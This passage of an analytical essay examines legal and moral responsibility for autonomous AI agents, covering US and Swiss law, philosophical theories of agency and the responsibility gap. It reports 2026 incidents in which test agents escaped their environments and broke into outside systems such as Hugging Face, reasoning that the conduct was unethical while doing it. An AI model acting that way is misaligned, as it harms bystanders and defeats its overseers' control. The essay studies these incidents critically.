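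Justice Department policy makes prosecution harder still, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made their access unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under present law. Kiran Raj, another former official, told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the attacks (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

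Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, took the opposite view at a Senate hearing. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI would make them read like an indictment with a confession in it. The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds what prosecutors lack, a human being with a guilty mind whose crime the law can attribute to an employer. American courts can convict a company of what an employee does at work if the employee was acting at least partly for its benefit, but they have no such rule for software.

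The substitution also produces a different result for Anthropic. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), some of its models were told they were in a simulation, which was untrue because of a configuration error. A human employee who believed this would have thought the targets were part of the exercise, and so would have had a good defence. The people who set up the test apparently did not know about the error. So even with a human in the model's place, there might be nobody who intended unauthorized access.

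Some of OpenAI's agents produced text that looks more incriminating. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a legal complaint that quotes reasoning calling the conduct "out of scope and unethical". A court would have to decide whether to treat such text as knowledge, and whose, as it would with an AI agent's notes about a suspiciously cheap printer. Raj expects that it will be hard to attribute an AI agent's intention to the company. If nobody at OpenAI read the text until after the attack, it shows little about what anyone there intended at the time, although it may show that better monitoring could have stopped the attack.

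### The Morris worm

The nearest American precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security and had tried to limit the copying, but he misjudged how fast the program would spread. It disabled machines at universities, military sites and other institutions. Morris had not directed the program to each machine or meant to cause the damage.

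A federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction. It held that the word "intentionally" in the statute applied to the access and not to the damage, so the government did not have to prove that he meant to disable anything. It also did not matter that the program had found particular machines on its own, because Morris had written it to enter computers he had no permission to use in that way.

In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish offer *Morris* as guidance for the July incidents because Morris's program also kept causing harm without further direction. The comparison is sound on that point. Under it, a hacker who told an AI agent to break into any bank it could would have no defense in claiming not to have chosen the bank. But the July incidents lack the intent present in *Morris*. Morris's program was meant to enter computers without authorization, while OpenAI and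 Anthropic meant their models to attack test systems that they were entitled to attack.

A shooting range is a closer comparison. Someone who fires at a target and hits a walker behind it has fired intentionally, but has not intentionally shot the walker. If the range had no proper barrier, the shooter and the owner may be guilty of recklessness or liable for negligence, but a court cannot treat either wrong as an intentional shooting just because the shooter pulled the trigger on purpose.

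### Innocent agents

Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where her own young child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the poison to reach the baby that way.

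American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who wilfully causes another to do something that would be a crime if the person causing it did it directly. Strictly, a program is not an innocent agent, because the doctrine concerns human beings, but this makes no difference to a deliberate criminal's guilt. A thief who tells an AI agent to empty someone's bank account is guilty whether a court calls the agent a tool or compares it to the nurse's child. If the agent took an unexpected route to the money, that would not excuse the thief, just as an unexpected route did not excuse the mother.

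Innocent agency works by joining one person's guilty mind to another's act. In the July incidents, there may have been no guilty mind. If anything, the usual pattern was reversed, since the people had not intended a break-in and the software had generated text describing its own conduct as wrong. Even if the software had a guilty mind, the doctrine has no rule for attributing it to the person who set the software going.

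### The program that bought ecstasy

A Swiss art project shows how a person can intend a result without choosing it. In 2014 the artists' group !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote a program called the *Random Darknet Shopper*. With a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin, it bought randomly chosen items from an online market known for illegal goods and had them posted to a gallery in St. Gallen for display. Its purchases included trainers, cigarettes, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

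In January 2015, just after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor seized the work. Three months later the authorities returned everything except the ecstasy, which they destroyed, and dropped the case. They accepted that showing the drugs served a legitimate purpose, because the exhibition raised questions of public interest. They did not base the decision on the fact that the program had chosen the pills. One of the artists, Domagoj Smoljo, had said that the group was responsible for everything the program did because they had run the code.

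He was probably right about the law. Under the Swiss criminal code, someone acts intentionally if they think a result is possible and accept it. The artists had picked a market full of drugs and left the choice of items to chance, so buying drugs was hardly an accident. Likewise, people who send an AI agent to such a market with a vague instruction could intend a purchase they never specified.

This standard would be easier than the American one to apply to the July incidents, but the result would still be uncertain. Someone who recognises a danger but trusts that it will not occur acts negligently under Swiss law, not intentionally. A company could point to its isolated test environment as evidence that it trusted its barriers. A prosecutor would then ask how often its staff had already seen models get past them.

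### Recklessness, negligence and defective products

Cohen and colleagues think one part of the CFAA avoids the problem of intent. It covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and tested the model in an environment with some connection to outside networks. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

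The difficulty is that the statute requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged cars. However, Porsche had meant to send the update to those cars, whereas OpenAI had not meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. An executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but it cannot remove the crime's requirement of intentional access.

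Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues that the companies' position gets weaker with every incident. He told Johnson that only the first company to have one could say it had not known that its models might behave like this. His argument is persuasive about carelessness but weaker for a crime that requires intent, because a company can know that something may happen again without meaning it to. A company that deliberately avoided checking its logs would be in a worse position, since American courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

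Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which predates autonomous agents. The firm asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real damage. Prosecutors would then not have to find someone who intended the break-in, but they would need a standard for careful testing, which hardly existed in July 2026.

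Civil claims for negligence already work this way. The injured party has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. They don't have to show that anyone wanted the harm. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who keeps a tiger without locking its cage. The comparison recalls the old English rule on dangerous animals, although under that rule keepers were liable even if they had been careful.

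Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, together with the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record could show that the company took care, but it could also prove that named people knew about the risk and went ahead.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a claimant could also bring a product liability claim, arguing that an AI agent was defective because it lacked adequate guardrails or did not ask for human approval before an important step. The court would probably consider whether a safer design was feasible. A developer might also be liable for failing to warn. These theories fit an agent sold to customers better than an unsold experimental model, and they would suit the user of a shopping agent more than Hugging Face, which was a bystander to someone else's test.

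### Lawsuits and charges since July

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), but a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. LASST claims that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's computer crime law covers knowingly causing access as well as gaining it, so LASST does not have to show that a person at OpenAI entered the systems directly.

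LASST also relies on a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It still has to prove that someone at OpenAI had the necessary knowledge. It must also show an injury of its own, since it was not the victim of the attack. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public instead of doing other work. LASST is asking for a court order against further unauthorized access, not for damages. OpenAI has called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

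The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, avoids some of these obstacles by relying on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. OpenAI responded by pointing to its strengthened safeguards and published reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026).

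The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference between the two could matter a good deal if a court ever has to decide what the company knew. Staff who ignored clear signs might have been wilfully blind, whereas staff who missed them were at most careless. The state may not have to prove which it was to get an injunction against unsafe testing.

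*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no criminal charges had followed by 13 October. None appears to have been announced by early December. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress in September that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. Two senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

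## What philosophers require of an agent

The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool while interpreting the word "whoever" in a statute, and it did not have to explain what would make software more than a tool. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes something an agent, mostly with people and animals in mind, and several have recently applied their answers to AI.

In the widest sense, an agent is anything that makes something happen. Alvarez and Hyman, in *Agents and their Actions*, point out that people say both that beavers build dams and that oxygen rusts iron. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, describes a tension between the philosophical uses of the word "agent" and its use in AI research.

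Most philosophers ask what distinguishes the beaver from the oxygen. Their answers are easiest to compare on the same examples: a thermostat, a wildlife camera triggered by body heat, a spider, a macaque pressing a shutter button, a chess program, and an AI agent like the one that booked Andrew's gym classes.

### Acting for a reason

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) asked what distinguishes the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. He concluded that an event is a person's action if the person did it intentionally under at least one description. In one of his examples, a man spills his coffee. If he empties the cup on purpose, he has acted. If he empties it thinking it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still his action, because he meant to empty the cup even though he did not mean to spill coffee. If someone jogs his arm and the coffee spills, he has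 not acted.

On this theory, to act intentionally is to act for a reason. The reason is a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. It must also cause the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates why with Larry, who wants a haircut and a cream soda and believes that his barber can supply both. Either desire would justify the trip. If Larry goes for the haircut, Davidson would say that this is because his desire for a haircut, and not his desire for a soda, caused him to go.

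An action can also be described by its effects. Someone who flips a switch also lights the room and may unknowingly alert a prowler, and for Davidson this is all one action. By the same reasoning, when Andrew typed his request to move up the waiting list, he also removed a stranger from it, though unintentionally. But people usually don't describe an action by effects that depend on somebody else's choice. If Andrew had asked a friend to get him a better place and the friend had bribed the receptionist, few would say that Andrew had bribed anyone. So whether Andrew removed the stranger depends partly on whether the software was an agent.

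Under Davidson's theory of action, if the macaque pressed the button because it wanted to hear a click, then it also took a photograph, even if it had no idea what a photograph was. However, Davidson argued elsewhere that creatures without language have no beliefs, and on that view the macaque could not act for a reason. Someone could accept his theory of action but reject his claim about belief.

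Davidson also found a problem with his own account. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The right sort of want and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. In another example, a man shoots at an enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

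One common repair is to require the result to come about roughly as the person planned, but it is hard to say how closely it must match the plan. The mother in *R v Michael* was guilty of murder even though the poison reached her baby by a route she had not planned. Her baby still died of poisoning, as she had intended, whereas the gunman had not planned to kill by means of pigs.

### A spider's legs

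In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the creature guides it while it happens, whatever came before it. He therefore thought philosophers were wrong to keep repairing the causal account. By his definition, which Di Nucci quotes in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), behaviour is purposive when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course, and when an independent mechanism, rather than the interference itself, explains those adjustments. Such behaviour is an action if the creature itself guides it. When a person's pupils widen in the dark, the change has a purpose, but the person is not doing it.

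The climber is no longer a problem on this account, because he has lost control of his hand. A person can also guide something without intervening. Frankfurt's example is a driver who coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He is guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene, even if he never does. Someone who watches an AI agent's steps on a screen and could stop any of them in time is in much the same position, but someone who sets it a task and goes to bed is not.

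Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move because a boy has tied strings to them. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* reconstructs the argument he built on such cases:

1. Spiders do some things, while other things merely happen to them.
2. This contrast is the same in spiders as in people.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. Intention therefore cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
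5. So it cannot explain the contrast in people either.

*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* questions the third premise, with some reason. Certain jumping spiders reach their prey by detours that temporarily put it out of sight, which at least looks like pursuing a goal they are holding in mind. But the second premise seems weaker. A defender of Davidson can agree that the spider walks and the puppet spider doesn't, and add that people are capable of a further kind of action that spiders are not. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this by placing the spider's purposeful activity on a lower level than intentional action. On this view, Frankfurt's argument still shows that something can act without intentions, but not that intention is irrelevant to what people do.

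His account is harder to apply to machines than to spiders. A thermostat compensates when someone opens a window, but the pupil of an eye also compensates for changes in light, and it is unclear why the thermostat should count as a whole creature rather than as a part. An AI agent that tries another route when a website rejects its request adjusts its behaviour more flexibly, but it has no body to mark where it ends. In Perplexity's case, the instructions came from the company's servers and the requests left from the customer's laptop, so it isn't obvious which thing was guiding the behaviour.

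### Predicting by belief and desire

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An observer could study its circuits (the physical stance) or work from knowledge of its program (the design stance), but neither is practical during a game. It is much quicker to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and asking what a sensible player would do. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour people can reliably and extensively predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them.

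*The intentional stance* discusses an objection based on Dennett's own example of beings so good at physics that they can predict the stock market particle by particle. They would not need the shortcut of attributing beliefs and desires to people, so it might seem that people are believers only from the viewpoint of less capable observers. Dennett replied that these beings would miss a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone notices it. They could predict each movement that led to a particular sale of shares, but they would not see that a telephone call or a letter would have led to the same sale.

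A second objection is that the test is too easy to pass. Dennett allowed that one could say a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants to warm it. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a unity condition to exclude such cases. An animal seeks food in many ways in response to many sights and smells. A physiologist might find nothing that unites these episodes, but saying that the animal wants food does unite them. A thermostat does one thing in response to one kind of change, so describing its switch explains everything that saying it wants to warm the room would explain. The condition seems right, and the wildlife camera fails it for the same reason.

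An AI agent passes Bennett's test more easily than a chess program does. An agent trying to get its user into a full class may search for another session, join a waiting list or look for a weakness in the booking system. It would be hard to say what these commands have in common without mentioning the goal.

### Plans and committees

Michael Bratman, whose theory Yao applied to AI, thought that an account of human beings needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. A person can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, and still do nothing until they form an intention to go. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment to a plan. Once committed, the person stops weighing the alternatives unless something significant changes. They work out the means, such as when to book, and rule out conflicting options, such as a meeting at the same hour. A rational person's plans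 must also be consistent with one another and with their beliefs. People need plans because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

Bratman was describing what is distinctive about human agency, not setting a minimum for every agent. A chess program can look many moves ahead, but it works out each move afresh, with no commitment to the line it preferred before. An AI agent comes closer to human planning because it can produce a list of subgoals, keep the list in its input and work through it. Its commitment is still fragile, since a line of text hidden in a web page can sometimes make it drop the plan entirely.

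Plans can also belong to groups. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations, such as companies and courts, are agents over and above their members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues for this from two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of what certain organisations do without treating them as agents, as when they analyse the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. The second is that if a property is indispensable to an explanation, we have a provisional reason to think it is real. Crowds and the pedestrians in a street do not qualify, because treating them as one agent does not improve any explanation.

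A group can make a decision that every member would reject, so its decision is not always just its members' decisions added together. Suppose a committee of three appoints a lecturer only if the candidate is good at research, good at teaching and easy to work with. Ana doubts the research, Ben doubts the teaching, and Chloe thinks the candidate would be difficult, so each of them would reject the candidate. But if they vote on the three criteria separately, the candidate passes each by two votes to one, and the committee makes the appointment. List and Pettit proved more generally that a group cannot always form consistent judgements by settling each issue from the members' views on that issue alone.

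The committee's decision depends on the votes, but no individual person reached its conclusion. If it was a decision, then a decision can exist without an individual who made it. However, the members agreed to the procedure and could overturn the result, so the example supports the claim that AI systems can make decisions less directly than it may seem to.

### Tests written for machines

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders proposed three conditions for agency, none of which mentions beliefs. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings affect each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that experience can change the rules it follows. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features an observer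 takes into account. A program that learns to play noughts and crosses looks adaptable to its opponent, but someone who reads the code sees a fixed rule for updating some numbers.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent of this kind as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They wanted to be able to identify a program as the source of a wrong even if no human had done anything wrong, but they did not conclude that people should blame the program.

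Deborah Johnson replied in *Computer Systems* (2006) that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. Much like Davidson, she held that behaviour counts as action only if a mental state, such as a belief or desire, causes it. A computer's internal states cause what it does, but she denied that it can intend anything, a capacity she tied to human freedom. She considered it a moral entity, unlike a rock, because its designers and users have built their own purposes into it. Her point about purposes is persuasive for a bank's payment software, but weaker for a step that neither the designer nor the user had in mind, such as removing a particular customer from a waiting list.

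List returned to the question in 2021 and proposed that an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. List agrees with Dennett that useful predictions are evidence of agency, but thinks the agent must really have the states. He regards some weaker systems as advanced tools, but he regards systems that act fairly freely where much is at stake as "genuine decision-makers, perhaps for the first time in human history".

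He also argues that building something does not make its actions the builder's. He compares this to parents, who help to make their children who they are, yet an adult child is a separate agent. The comparison is only partly successful, because parents cannot run a child through millions of exercises and adjust its brain until it behaves as they wish, which is roughly what developers do with a model.

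List's conditions may also be too broad. A thermostat has a metal strip that bends with the temperature and a dial that sets the target, and it switches the heating on when the temperature falls below the target. On a literal reading of the conditions, it has a representation, a goal and a capacity to act. To exclude it, List would need to say more about what counts as a representation.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids drawing a single line. He describes agency along five dimensions:

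- goal-directedness, or seeking out certain states and maintaining them despite disturbance
- autonomy, or starting and directing one's own behaviour, especially through learning
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help
- planning over longer periods
- intentionality, or acting for reasons one can reflect on

A chess engine reaches the first, but a pocket calculator does not, because it does not keep working toward any state. Dung places ChatGPT low on autonomy, since it does nothing until someone enters a prompt, and low on efficacy, since it only produces text. An AI agent can run on the same model and score higher on both, because the surrounding program acts on the text. Agency in this sense belongs to the model and the program together, which may be why it is awkward to ask whether "the model" decided something.

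### Six examples compared

Few of these philosophers discussed all six examples, so most entries below apply their conditions to new cases. Bratman's column shows whether each example can make and keep plans.

| | Davidson | Frankfurt | Dennett | Bratman | Floridi and Sanders | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Doubtful | Barely | No | No | Arguably |
| Wildlife camera | No | No | Barely | No | No | Doubtful |
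| Spider | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Macaque | Yes, if animals have beliefs | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Disputed | Doubtful | Yes | No | Only if it learns | Yes |
| AI agent | Disputed | Arguably | Yes | Partly | Yes, as users see it | Yes |

Davidson and Frankfurt reach different conclusions about the spider because they disagree about whether every action needs a reason. Better observations of spiders would help only if they showed that spiders have beliefs after all. The dispute about the macaque is over whether a creature needs language to believe anything. Most people who have lived with a dog would probably say that a creature can have beliefs without language.

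The chess program raises a different question, whether a state that functions as a belief is a belief. Dennett would say it is, because he thinks there is nothing more to having a belief. Johnson would disagree. List requires the state to be real, but accepts one produced by biology, electronics or a committee.

The wildlife camera is not clearly an agent under any of these accounts, although it determines the moment of exposure and its owner does not. A person can therefore fail the control test even when the machine has not chosen anything.

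### The argument that AI agents decide

The most convincing argument for AI decisions does not rely on how human the software sounds. It can be put like this:

1. To decide is to settle on one of several possible courses because of how one represents the situation and what one is trying to achieve.
2. An AI agent has states that represent the situation and a goal, and together they cause it to produce one command instead of another.
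3. An AI agent therefore decides.

The second premise needs the most support. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds some in how programmers build what it calls language agents. Its main example is Smallville, a virtual town of characters that run on a language model. Each character's program stores observations in ordinary sentences, draws more general conclusions from them and prompts the model for a plan based on the character's beliefs and desires. A programmer can open the file and read what the character is supposed to want. That is much more direct evidence than anyone has about a spider, although it leaves open whether the sentences work as beliefs or only describe them.

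Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a system becomes an agent through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, but not through supervised learning, in which it learns to match correct answers. He reasons that reinforcement learning makes a system sensitive to what an output is good for. For example, a system can learn to log in to a website because this makes a rewarded booking possible later, even though logging in earns no reward by itself. Language models first learn to predict text, which on Butlin's account would not make them agents, but developers now also use reinforcement learning to train them on multi-step tasks. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, also treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems.

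Butlin has since gone further, arguing that a system acts for reasons if it uses a model of its surroundings to compare the outcomes of possible actions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines every agent, natural or artificial, by a similar ability. Dung objects that comparing outcomes is only goal-directed control. Philosophers usually mean more by a reason, and he suggests that a system might need to be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

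Psychologists test for goal-directed control by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat immediately presses less, it was acting for the food, and if it carries on, it was acting from habit. A similar test for an AI agent would be to tell it, halfway through booking a class, that its user has broken an ankle. A capable agent would probably stop, and might cancel the user's other classes too, even if nobody had trained it for that situation. This would be good evidence that a goal was controlling its behaviour, and neither the thermostat nor the camera could do anything similar.

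Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the boldest position, arguing in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that advanced language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They reason from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question normally requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and action requires intention. They reject objections such as "it is just predicting words", because a low-level description of a system does not rule out a higher-level one. People have beliefs even though their brains can be described as cells exchanging signals.

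That is a fair answer to the reply, but their starting point is weaker. A critic can accept that a model answers questions in the sense that a speaking clock tells the time, and deny that this requires knowledge.

### The argument that they only appear to

Language models learn from text in which people explain what they want and why they chose it, so a model would produce similar sentences whether or not it was making a decision. Its fluent reasons are therefore poor evidence that it made one. Critics add that the software lacks several things that real decisions require.

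In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that the meaning of a model's output comes from the people who wrote and read the text, much as the meaning of a road sign does. He also argues that a model does not own its outputs as commitments, and that reasons do not guide it. Most models sample, which means they pick each word at random from a weighted list of candidates. Keshet denies that the resulting variation amounts to choice.

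He is right about sampling, but it matters less than his title suggests. The decision could lie in the computation that makes one command very likely and another very unlikely, rather than in the random step, and that computation still runs when the operator switches the randomness off. The argument about borrowed meaning also has a possible answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a theory on which a model's words do refer to things, because the model uses a reliable link between its internal states and the world. It adds, reasonably, that the theory does not show that the model refers to anything intentionally, and it finds no strong evidence of genuine agency.

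The point about commitment is stronger. A woman who decides to leave her job can remember the decision, defend it, regret it and feel bound by it. An AI agent told to argue for one airline and then for its rival will argue equally forcefully for both. Its goal seems to last only as long as the instruction. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, similarly deny that current AI has genuine agency, because it works within rigid limits set by objectives that people programmed. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, suggests that an agent is something that things can be "up to", and questions whether language models are agents in that sense.

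An employee also gets goals from someone else. A travel clerk who books flights to Oslo all morning has no personal interest in Oslo, but she took the job for reasons of her own, such as the pay, and could refuse or resign. If an AI agent has no goals beyond the task, it has no basis for accepting or rejecting the task. Developers do train models to refuse some requests, which gives the models tendencies that persist from one user to the next. A central question in the dispute is whether such a tendency is the model's own value or only a boundary that somebody else set, and this is hard to settle by experiment.

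Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different things by "deciding". Keshet wants the agency that moral responsibility requires, and commitment may well be part of that. But people decide many things without much commitment. A clerk with no view about Oslo still decides which of two flights to book. By that ordinary standard, the gym software probably did decide to remove a customer, because it selected that step as a means to the user's goal, and neither its user nor its makers had specified the step. This does not imply that the software wanted a better place in the queue.

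### Deciding and being conscious

None of this requires the software to feel anything. Dung defines his five dimensions without reference to consciousness, meaning subjective experience. One reason is that consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, and if agency depended on it, nobody could say which systems were agents until that problem was solved. Cappelen and Dever also leave consciousness out of their argument. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), quotes Dennett's early view that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious.

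People can also have one without the other. An experienced driver may change lanes to avoid a lorry while thinking about dinner, and not remember it a minute later. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious and can plan and reason, but can move little except their eyes. Dung counts them as agents who lack only efficacy.

Some philosophers would resist the separation. They might say that the driver's choice counts as hers only because she could have brought it to mind, and that a reason nobody could ever be aware of is just a cause. Dung admits that it is controversial whether acting for reasons requires consciousness. He suggests that a system might instead own its reasons by representing them as reasons and revising them. An AI agent can write a criticism of its own plan and then change the plan but, as with an agent's notes about a purchase, it is difficult to establish that the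 criticism caused the change.

Judges have tended to treat the two questions as one. The D.C. Circuit did so when it remarked that machines lack minds and intentions, and the *Pintarich* majority required a mental process without saying whether it had to be conscious. This omission did not affect the outcome in *Pintarich*, because the tax officer was conscious throughout and had still reached no conclusion about the interest.

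## Moral responsibility and the responsibility gap

Even if the gym software decided to remove a customer from the waiting list, it may not deserve blame. A fox that raids a henhouse is an agent on most philosophical accounts, because it has a goal and looks for another way in when it finds the door shut, but nobody thinks it did anything wrong. People are morally responsible for an action if it would be fair to blame or praise them for it. Moral responsibility is narrower than legal liability, which can fall on an employer who did nothing wrong.

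### Control, knowledge and reasons

Most philosophers think that responsibility requires both control and knowledge. A man blown into a market stall by a gale has no control over the damage he does. The nurse in *R v Michael* controlled where she put the poison but did not know what it was. Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. A driver who reverses without looking doesn't know that a cyclist is behind the car, but she is to blame for not knowing.

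Control is harder to define, because everything people do has causes they did not choose, such as their genes and upbringing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains that some philosophers believe humans have a special power to escape such causes, while others conclude that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, provided the causes work in the right way. If compatibilists are right, an AI agent would not be excused merely because its training and input determined its output.

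John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential 1998 compatibilist account holds that people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of situations, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic man who sees somebody collapse in the street may know that he should help but be unable to leave the house, so his phobia can excuse him. Second, the process must be the person's own. This requires people to see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may judge them for those choices. Victims of brainwashing fail this condition, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it because she knowingly chose that method.

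A dog that steals a chicken from the kitchen table responds to some reasons, since it would leave the chicken alone if its owner were watching. But it would make no difference to the dog that the chicken was a sick neighbour's only meal, because dogs do not recognise moral reasons. A four-year-old sometimes recognises them, and may put down a stone when her father explains that throwing it would hurt her brother, but ignore the same explanation when she is tired. She is also only beginning to understand that other people can hold her actions against her. Adults therefore blame her gently, if at all, and largely to teach her.

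An AI agent is harder to classify. If its user mentions that the person ahead in the queue needs the class on medical advice, a current model may well leave that person alone, which no dog would do. It might respond to moral reasons more often than the child does. It does worse on ownership. A model can say it accepts blame, but it can also say so on request when it has done nothing wrong, so the statement is weak evidence that it regards the act as its own.

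*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with every capacity needed for moral agency would lack responsibility because of its history, much as brainwashing can undermine a person's responsibility. But children don't choose their upbringing either, so excluding all robots would require showing that training a machine is always more like brainwashing than like education. That seems likely for a system that cannot examine the values its developers gave it, but less clear for one that can examine and reject them.

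### Matthias and the learning lift

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns, it will often be unfair to blame the people who make or use it, even if the machine itself cannot be responsible. The instructions for an ordinary product, whether written or understood, let users know what to expect and so give them control. A user who burns down the house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

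Matthias contrasts this with lifts in an office building that learn from the flow of passengers. During a conference on the 34th floor, for example, they might learn to wait there when idle. Suppose an executive misses an important meeting after waiting half an hour for such a lift. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted the delay. The delay was also not an ordinary defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

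His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
3. Supervision does not always restore control, because the machine may work too fast, have better information than the supervisor, or operate where no expert is available.
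4. People will go on using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. There will therefore be more and more harms for which it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

The second step needs adjusting for many of today's AI agents because their models' internal numbers stay fixed while people use them. These agents are unpredictable mainly because nobody wrote their rules and because they meet situations nobody tested. This unpredictability is enough for Matthias's argument, since the first step concerns prediction rather than learning.

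The first step is more doubtful. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning. He also accepts that some losses are nobody's fault and that society bears the cost, as when a Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm while its operator's radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. A missed meeting may belong in the same category. His example of a robot pet is more troubling, because the pet learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child.

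The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents a version of the argument in which people become less responsible as they lose the ability to control a technology or intervene in what it does. This version is easier to defend because blame also comes in degrees, but it leaves open whether responsibility ever falls to zero.

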